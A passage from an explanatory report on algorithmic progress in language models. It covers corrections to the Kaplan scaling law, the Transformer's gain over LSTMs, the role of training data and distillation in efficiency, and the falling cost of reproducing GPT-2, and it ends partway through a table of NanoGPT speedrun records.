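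| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 |

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling gradually to zero over that length. To estimate the loss from training on less text, they used losses from much earlier in these runs, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned for that shorter length would have reached a lower loss, so Kaplan's method made training on less text look worse than it was.

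This explanation was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the faulty rule and then corrected one choice at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each step, on two text collections.

| Step | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
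| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal signals into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend across sizes.

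The warmup is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it 3,000 steps long for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was longer than the best length for the entire training run, so they needed extra text to finish the warmup. This made small models appear to need a lot of data, which in turn made model size seem to matter more as budgets grew. The batches were also too large for small models, whose best runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

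The learning rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed changed the exponent by only about 0.03. In the last step of their analysis, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warmup and still got an exponent close to 0.5.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. These make up a large part of a small model and a negligible part of a large one. In the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, the total number of parameters is approximately

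N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embeddings. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million, and Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, limited them to Kaplan's range of sizes and counted parameters as Kaplan did. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models, for which the exponent was 0.74 without the embeddings and 0.49 with them.

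Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to counting, but in the experiments of Porian and colleagues, counting explains a little under half. The results differ partly because they start from different figures. Pearce and Song explain Kaplan's 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size, whereas the table above starts near the uncorrected figure of 0.88.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is still used, but only to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that developers deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. It still attributes Kaplan's error to extrapolating from the early part of training, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

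### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to the compute budgets of 2023's leading models, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by their trend line. They then combined the result with the calculated gain from Chinchilla's rule and with the gains that did not depend on scale.

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
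| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The total is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it. The factor of 2.6 roughly matches the joint gain of 1.33 from the newer Transformer components times the assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models.

These figures come from the November 2026 version. The first version, a year earlier, gave a factor of 725 for the Transformer and a total of 6,930, and Gundlach and colleagues still give the higher total in their ICML 2026 abstract. For the larger budgets of 2025, the first version gave a total of 21,400. The share due to scale-dependent changes was around 90% each time, so it is more stable than the total.

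The figure of 3.7 for correcting Kaplan's rule is higher than the losses calculated above for GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, although those models used larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the rule exactly, but they may not have.

Treating Kaplan's rule as a stage of progress also understates the Transformer's contribution. The LSTMs in this comparison already balance parameters and text well, so the fairest test of the architecture is a Transformer that does too. That Transformer beats them by 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300-fold. The factor of 3.7 is then part of the Transformer's gain, and the 2022 correction only restored what the 2020 mistake had hidden. On this accounting, the switch to the Transformer is responsible for 88% of the total.

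A total gain of 3,360-fold over the 11 years from 2012 is about 2.1-fold a year. This total is smaller than the target of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Published estimates of the gains from datasets and tokenizers multiply to 4.8, which could explain most of the difference, but separate gains often multiply to more than the joint gain, as those from the Transformer components did. The 22,000 figure is also doubtful, because no pair of models in Ho and colleagues' own data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Coming close to it is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction is right.

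### One series of models, two rates of progress

When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their training compute, which grows about 4.2-fold a year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

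The table shows this for a series that begins with an assumed 1,000-fold advantage over LSTMs.

| Year | Training compute relative to the start | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over dense Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |

Nobody invents a new algorithm during these three years. The third column rises because an LSTM would fall further behind the Transformer as the compute budget grows. Effective compute grows 6.8-fold a year measured in LSTM compute and 4.2-fold measured in dense-Transformer compute. Both figures are correct, but a developer who already uses Transformers can expect only the 4.2-fold growth from more hardware.

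The 0% depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models bring a constant gain of a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues did not train such models, and they chose this factor as a cautious summary of other studies. They accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might bring gains that grow with scale, in which case the values in the last column would rise as well.

The example also shows why a regression on publication dates can mislead. If compute grows steadily and an old invention becomes more valuable with more compute, the data show steady yearly progress even when new ideas are rare. Forecasts that extrapolate this progress therefore depend on whether compute keeps growing.

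Because the gain grows with scale, developers with more compute also benefit more. The gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year while compute grows 4.2-fold, which implies that it scales roughly as C^0.34, where C is compute. A research group with a thousandth of a large company's compute would therefore get a gain only about a tenth as large from the same published architecture. Measured by the LSTM compute needed to match each developer's model, the group's disadvantage would grow from 1,000-fold to about 10,000-fold. The gap in actual compute would still be 1,000-fold, but the same ratio makes a larger difference to the loss with Transformers than with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new architectures could increase inequality between developers even when everyone can use them.

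### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of the argument is its extrapolation from the experiments, which support the direction of the effect much better than its size. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the study's conclusions extend to budgets as high as 10²³. An error of 0.1 in the exponent of the gain would change the Transformer's factor in 2023 from 352 to about 110 or 1,100. A change of about 0.06 would be enough to explain the fall from 725 to 352 between the two versions.

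The slope of the LSTM curve also depends on design choices. Gundlach and colleagues used one LSTM layer at every size, while their Transformers became deeper as they became wider. One layer clearly beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested, so the choice was reasonable for those runs, but it may not be for an LSTM with billions of parameters. A better design for large sizes would reduce the extrapolated gap. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have tuned Transformers for years.

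Poor tuning of small Transformers can also make the loss curve start too high and so look too steep. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better optimizer settings lowered the loss a lot in small models but only slightly in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the specific errors in Kaplan's set-up by using small batches and a warmup that lasted 10% of each run. Their Transformer exponent of 0.094 also falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that they cite from Porian and colleagues, but no comparable check exists for the LSTM.

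Newer recurrent networks make it doubtful that recurrence itself caused the poor scaling. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. With the same training compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss, and its advantage grew with context length. The Transformer's large gain over the LSTM is therefore a gain over the plain design available in 2012, not over the best recurrent network that anyone could build.

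Data could change these findings further, because Gundlach and colleagues did not test its effect. They cite a study in which the best dataset gave a tenfold efficiency gain, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Better data can also change the exponent of a scaling law, and the gain from it would then depend on compute too.

Ho thinks data quality explains some recent progress better than scale dependence does, because models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. The study also leaves out post-training, which is less of a problem for the years up to 2023 than for later ones. Ho still gives the result considerable weight, but he does not want to rely too heavily on one study. His figures come from the study's first version.

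### Sanderson's test at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues independently drew a similar distinction. They call an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at small scale but helps a lot at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They classify the Transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20 to 50.

That range comes from published results on translation. The basic Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. A larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as ConvS2S Ensemble, which used 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. ConvS2S Ensemble was a group of convolutional networks, not an LSTM. Running several networks together takes a lot of compute for a small improvement, so the ratio of 52 probably exaggerates the gain from the architecture.

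Even so, these comparisons used budgets at least a hundred times larger than any of Gundlach's LSTM runs, and they are the closest available check on the extrapolation. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 91-fold at 2017 budgets. Ho and colleagues, averaging over models of many sizes, estimated 7.2-fold in an early version of their regression and 9.6-fold later. All of these results suggest a large gain, but they differ on how large it was by 2017.

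Sanderson and colleagues also tested five other improvements on small GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run for the larger model.

| Improvement | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
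| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both hurt the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. This is consistent with compute-dependent improvements, but neither method reached a gain above 1, so the experiment does not show that they become useful at scale.

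The figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with one another. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42, lower than the unmodified model's 3.54, so its gain should have been above 1 by the study's own definition.

FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to avoid slow transfers of data but computes the same result, so its true gain in FLOP is a factor of 1, meaning no gain. The measured factor was 1.06, which suggests that noise can produce differences of a few percent. FlashAttention did shorten training of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

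Sanderson and colleagues classify the last three improvements in the table as compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the measurements are right, these improvements help less as models grow, so they benefit small developers most. Two model sizes and short training runs cannot establish a trend, but other evidence suggests that such improvements are common. According to Ho, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

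Sanderson and colleagues disagree most sharply with Gundlach and colleagues about mixture-of-experts models. Sanderson and colleagues classify them as compute-dependent and estimate a gain of 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues allow at most 2. The 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in data, hardware and many other respects. The 7 is the better estimate because it comes from a training speedup measured with operations per token held constant. Gundlach and colleagues rely mainly on other comparisons at equal compute, most of which found gains of about 2 or less.

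## Retraining GPT-2 with newer data and newer recipes

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training data, but several other experiments have. Most use GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, as their starting point because matching it now costs less than $100. So far, newer data has saved more compute than newer recipes, but the models were small, and the size of the saving depends heavily on the test.

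### Millidge's argument

Forecasters usually count all AI progress that doesn't come from compute as algorithmic progress. In August 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that they should treat data as a separate category, and that it accounts for a large part of what they call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho has since come close to the same view in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

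Millidge's main example is a pair of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks matching Qwen3's performance with Llama 2's data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models as evidence of large improvements at a fixed size and compute budget, and notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI companies with labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year.

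He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. He thinks models do better partly because their training increasingly resembles the tests. Nobody measures knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008, which Llama 2 probably still knows more about than Qwen3.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Qwen3's dataset is larger and better targeted, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. The revenue figures show that companies value expert data, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes". He makes exceptions for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and for mid-training (a stage on selected data after most of pre-training), though both depend on good data. He proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute each time, and would bet that the data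 matters more than the recipe.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one open model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function, initialization and learning-rate schedule. The text collections run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's training data and contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select text.

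Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the training dataset to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

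The table shows the compute-equivalent gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total for both changes is the published yearly rate compounded over six years.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Product of the two | 1.88 | 44 | 5.5 |
| Both together, as measured | 1.57 | 15 | 3.9 |

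Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold efficiency gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes and conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes. Measured in doublings, data contributed 1.9 times as much, or 66% of the sum of the two separate gains.

### The missing factor of three

If the gains from newer data and newer recipes were independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold gain. The measured joint gain is about 15-fold, with a range of 11 to 20 based on the error bars on the yearly rate. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination of data and recipe, switching to the newest recipe after switching to the newest data gave only a further 1.25-fold gain.

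Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a model in which each score is an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the data. This model explains 88% of the variance, leaving 12% for interactions and noise.

That result and the shortfall can both be right. Effects that add up in scores multiply in compute only if every combination's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and at the same rate. A sum of two effects can also fit the grid well overall but be wrong for the newest recipe on the newest data, the combination on which the joint gain depends. Each cell of the grid comes from a single training run, so noise makes it hard to tell whether either explains the shortfall.

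The shortfall could also arise without any interaction between data and recipe, if the recipe's benefit depends on scale. With the newest data, a model matches the old score at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any further reduction from the recipe starts from that small amount of compute, whereas the factor of 3.7 comes from a comparison with a model trained on 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the recipe helps more at larger scales, multiplying the two figures overstates the total. Patel and Han do expect some recipe changes, such as OLMo-2's extra normalization, to matter more at scale.

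Whatever the cause of the shortfall, multiplying the separate gains would overstate the joint gain. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined Transformer components. A Shapley decomposition of the joint gain attributes a factor of 7.0 to data and 2.1 to the recipe, or shares of 72% and 28%. Data still contributes more, but its separate gain of 12-fold overstates what it adds for a developer who also has a modern recipe.

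### What the small runs leave out

The result depends on which dataset represents each year. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile is newer. The Pile contains research papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, which help little with easy English multiple-choice questions. The ranking might well be different on a coding benchmark. The NeoX recipe beat the GPT-2 recipe at the smaller budgets but lost to it at 10¹⁹ FLOP, perhaps because of noise in the benchmark scores.

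Tuning is another source of error. Patel and Han adjusted the learning rate for each recipe but apparently not for each dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) reports an experiment that trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on two versions of one dataset, one deduplicated more strictly than the other. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better, on both the loss and the benchmarks. Such an error is unlikely to create a 12-fold gain, but it could easily change the smaller year-to-year differences.

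OpenWebText's small size hardly affected the comparison. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. Above roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, training would have to repeat text. The 12-fold gain therefore comes from the content of the newer datasets rather than their size, though their size would be a further advantage at larger budgets.

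The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is near the bottom of the range Ho and colleagues gave for their threefold estimate. Patel and Han note that their runs exclude better tokenizers, longer contexts and any gains that appear only at scale. The two estimates also use different metrics. Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed texts such as Wikipedia articles, and Byrnes thinks better training data improves this only slightly. A large effect of data on OLMES is therefore weak evidence that data explains the threefold estimate, although it fits Millidge's claim about benchmarks.

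Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on recipes was unimportant. They think its main value was making larger compute budgets usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research on architectures and software aimed to prevent these problems. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not capture this benefit, because the old recipe still works at that scale.

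### How filtering works

The most detailed public tests of filtering come from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*. They kept the training recipe fixed at each model size and varied only the data. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and built their dataset in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A program separates the main text from the page's code and menus. Using a better program than the archive's own raised scores by at least 2.5 points.
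2. **Rules.** Simple rules discard spam and other obvious rubbish.
3. **Deduplication.** Another program removes repeated documents and paragraphs.
4. **Classification.** A classifier rates every remaining document, and only the top 10% stay.

The scores are on CORE, an average over 22 tests in which 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy.

The classifier that worked best was a very simple one that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2, while asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. In tests with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the choice of good examples made a larger difference.

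| Examples of good text | Share of documents kept | CORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, an existing dataset built using only rules and deduplication, scored 36.9, so filtering for text that resembled Wikipedia was worse than not using a classifier. The best examples were answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. These are closer in form to benchmark questions than encyclopedia articles are, which supports Millidge's view that good data is largely data that resembles the test.

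Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

DataComp-LM also compared its dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the larger FineWeb web collection. Both runs in each pair used a 7-billion-parameter model.

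| Dataset | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

DCLM-Baseline did better on both measures with half the tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2-fold. Two carefully filtered datasets of about the same age can therefore differ by more than the 1.51-fold gain that Patel and Han attribute to an average year of data progress. The model trained on 280 billion tokens also came close to Llama 2's CORE score of 49.2 and beat its MMLU score by 5 points, with a seventh of the compute. That comparison isolates the effect of the data less well, because Meta used its own recipe.

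### Why filtering may matter less for large models

Patel and Han give two reasons why their result may not carry over to the largest models. First, a small model can store little, so poor text takes up room it needs for better text, but a large model may have room for both. Second, strict filtering shrinks the supply of text. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and training for that long on DCLM-Baseline would mean going through it about four times. Repeated text teaches a model less than new text, so with enough repetition a larger collection of lower average quality becomes the better choice.

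The available experiments hardly test this. Li and colleagues found that small runs predicted which datasets would be best for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.84 for runs with 412 million parameters and 0.98 for runs with 2.8 billion. But they gave every run a pool of raw text 57 times larger than it needed. After a filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline's, such a pool still contains about nine tenths of the text a run needs, so hardly any text had to be repeated. A run of Llama 3's length would repeat far more. The best filter depends on how much text a developer needs, so the gain from better data probably depends on scale and could shrink as compute grows, unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

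### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

nanochat, an open-source program by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trains small language models on one machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its users compete to match GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as quickly as possible. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy reported doing better in 3.04 hours for about $73. This is a 600-fold fall over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

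Byrnes suggests the following rough division of the 600-fold fall. The last column gives each cause's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Cause | Factor | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Software that uses the hardware better | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Byrnes offers these numbers only to check that his general account of progress is plausible, and says he did not examine nanochat in detail. The hardware factor comes from a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. The other factors are guesses chosen to make the product match the overall figure.

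The compute figures provide a partial check on Byrnes's division. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 3.04-hour run. Karpathy believes that GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which implies about 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. On these figures, nanochat needed 22 times fewer operations, and each operation cost 27 times less. His division implies 40 times fewer operations, each costing 15 times less. OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2's training made over its text, and the estimate of 100 billion tokens could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so Byrnes's figures remain possible. But if the estimate is right, Byrnes credits data and algorithms with almost twice their actual contribution.

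Later entries on the leaderboard show one change of dataset in isolation, or nearly so.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic and a deeper model | 2.91 | 1.04 |
| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 1.05 |
| 4 March | ClimbMix dataset instead of FineWeb-Edu | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an automated research program | 1.80 | 1.12 |

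At $24 an hour, the last run cost about $43, a thousandth of the original price. The switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, accounts for 60% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy also went back to a shallower model in that run, so part of that 60% may come from the model change rather than the data.

He had tried other datasets, including DCLM, and every one made the results worse. This conflicts with tests by Li and colleagues, in which DCLM-Baseline clearly beat FineWeb-Edu on the same CORE measure. Their models were larger, and he had developed nanochat's settings while training on FineWeb-Edu, so a dataset's value may depend on scale, the recipe or both. The conflict is further evidence against treating data and recipe as independent.

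Small differences on the leaderboard also mean little. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven missed the target. The order of the training text affected the scores too, and he had not yet worked out why.

### Better data or better use of it

Hans Gundlach, first author on the LSTM and Transformer study, draws a different lesson from attempts to reproduce GPT-2. Karpathy matched the original's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of about 100 billion, a three- to fourfold gain. For the smallest GPT-2 model, he needed under 10 billion tokens, a gain of about tenfold.

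Much of this, Gundlach argues, came from how OpenAI used its text. GPT-2 probably read the same pages about ten times, while the replications read theirs once. OpenAI also did not yet know the best balance between parameters and tokens. With a larger collection of equally good text and a better balance, it might have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone saved a factor of 2 to 4, and that quality and use together saved 10 or more at some scales. (The NanoGPT speedrun, a related contest, fixes the dataset and so can't settle the matter.)

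Patel and Han's experiment removes most of the differences in how the data was used, because they chose the best split for every combination and their largest runs were probably short enough to go through OpenWebText only once. They still found a 12-fold gain from data, well above Gundlach's guess for data quality. But the two figures cover different years and tests, and the gain from data falls to about 4-fold if the newer recipe is applied first.

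Gundlach also warns that FineWeb-Edu may be closer to what HellaSwag tests, and he finds the case for data stronger on specialized benchmarks. He reads the published FineWeb results as showing a saving that is large early in training, then stays at roughly a fixed number of tokens, and later grows again. If so, the saving isn't a constant factor, and a single multiplier for data quality would be correct at only one budget.

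People can easily mistake better data for better algorithms, as a dispute in the replies to Byrnes shows. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two families of open models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute, which one reader took as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data had 20 times as much book text as the Pile, which both of the others used. No experiment has isolated either explanation, but the Pile's poor result in Patel and Han's grid makes Byrnes's more likely.

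### What distillation leaves out of the count

A dataset can also improve because another model wrote part of it or supplied the answers. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train that other model.

DistilBERT is a simple example. Its teacher, BERT, is a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words. In ordinary training, a model learns only from which word was correct. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained the student to reproduce BERT's probabilities for all the possible words. For a phrase such as "the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life" but also some probability to "future" and "story", and the student learns from all of these. The student has half as many layers as BERT and 40% fewer parameters. It scored 77.0 on a set of language tests, compared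 with BERT's 79.5.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that DistilBERT used 3% of its teacher's compute, but this figure seems to come from a comparison with the wrong model. Sanh and colleagues report training DistilBERT on 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. That is 2.9% of the 24,576 GPU-hours they give for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that took much more compute to train. They give no compute figure for BERT, the actual teacher, but DistilBERT probably used a larger share of BERT's compute than 3%.

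Their ablations show how much the student owed to its teacher.

| Change to the training method | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Start from random parameters instead of half of BERT's layers | −3.69 |
| Stop matching BERT's probabilities | −2.96 |
| Stop matching BERT's internal signals | −1.46 |
| Stop predicting the missing words in the text | −0.31 |

The only part of the method that would work without a teacher made little difference. Even the student's starting parameters come from the compute used to train BERT.

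A full count of distillation's compute includes training the student, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and a share of the teacher's training. Suppose a small model needs 10 units of compute to reach some score by ordinary training. With distillation it needs 2, plus 1 to run a teacher that took 50 units to train. The usual count, which includes only the student's training, gives a fivefold gain. Counting all of the teacher's training toward this one student brings the total to 53 units, more than five times the compute of ordinary training. Distillation breaks even only when about seven students share the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds, from a large set of controlled experiments, that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a limit on compute or tokens that depends on the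 student's size.

Synthetic text causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the finished dataset looks like any other. Microsoft used GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, to generate synthetic data for phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts such generation as training compute, but Epoch AI's estimates usually don't. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates because of both kinds of uncounted compute.

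Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) can still reduce the compute a student model needs for a broad set of abilities several-fold. This is why companies also do it with their competitors' models. In one of its examples, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training process, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

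This weakens Millidge's comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2. If other models wrote much of Qwen3's mathematics and code training data, some of what he calls data progress is compute that estimates for Qwen3 leave out. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain is less affected, because most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl and they did not study synthetic data.

One reader of Byrnes argued that better synthetic data is itself algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it, and gave AlphaGo Zero as an example. The comparison holds only if the compute used to produce the data is counted in both cases. AlphaGo Zero generated its own games during training, and this took most of its compute. For a language model trained on another model's text, the equivalent total includes the compute used to train that other model.

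## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public record of small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. All contestants must use the same training text, so almost all of the gains come from the model recipe and the software. Contestants publish the code behind every record, so the contest has an unusually complete history of small improvements.

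### Rules and record times

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) set the task of using eight H100 chips to train a network to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb. At that loss, the network gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 on average. The network has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and the target loss comes from Karpathy's reproduction of that model.

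Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of tokens. One entrant switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary nearly half the size and finished in 2.77 minutes when the record was 2.99, but Jordan ruled that the run did not count. Because results vary by chance, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

The first record, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the record times from January 2025 to October 2026, ending with Brunborg's own run of 6.7 seconds. That run is record 93 in the log and is about 400 times faster than the first. The table shows the six largest steps.

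| Record | Date | Main change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 |
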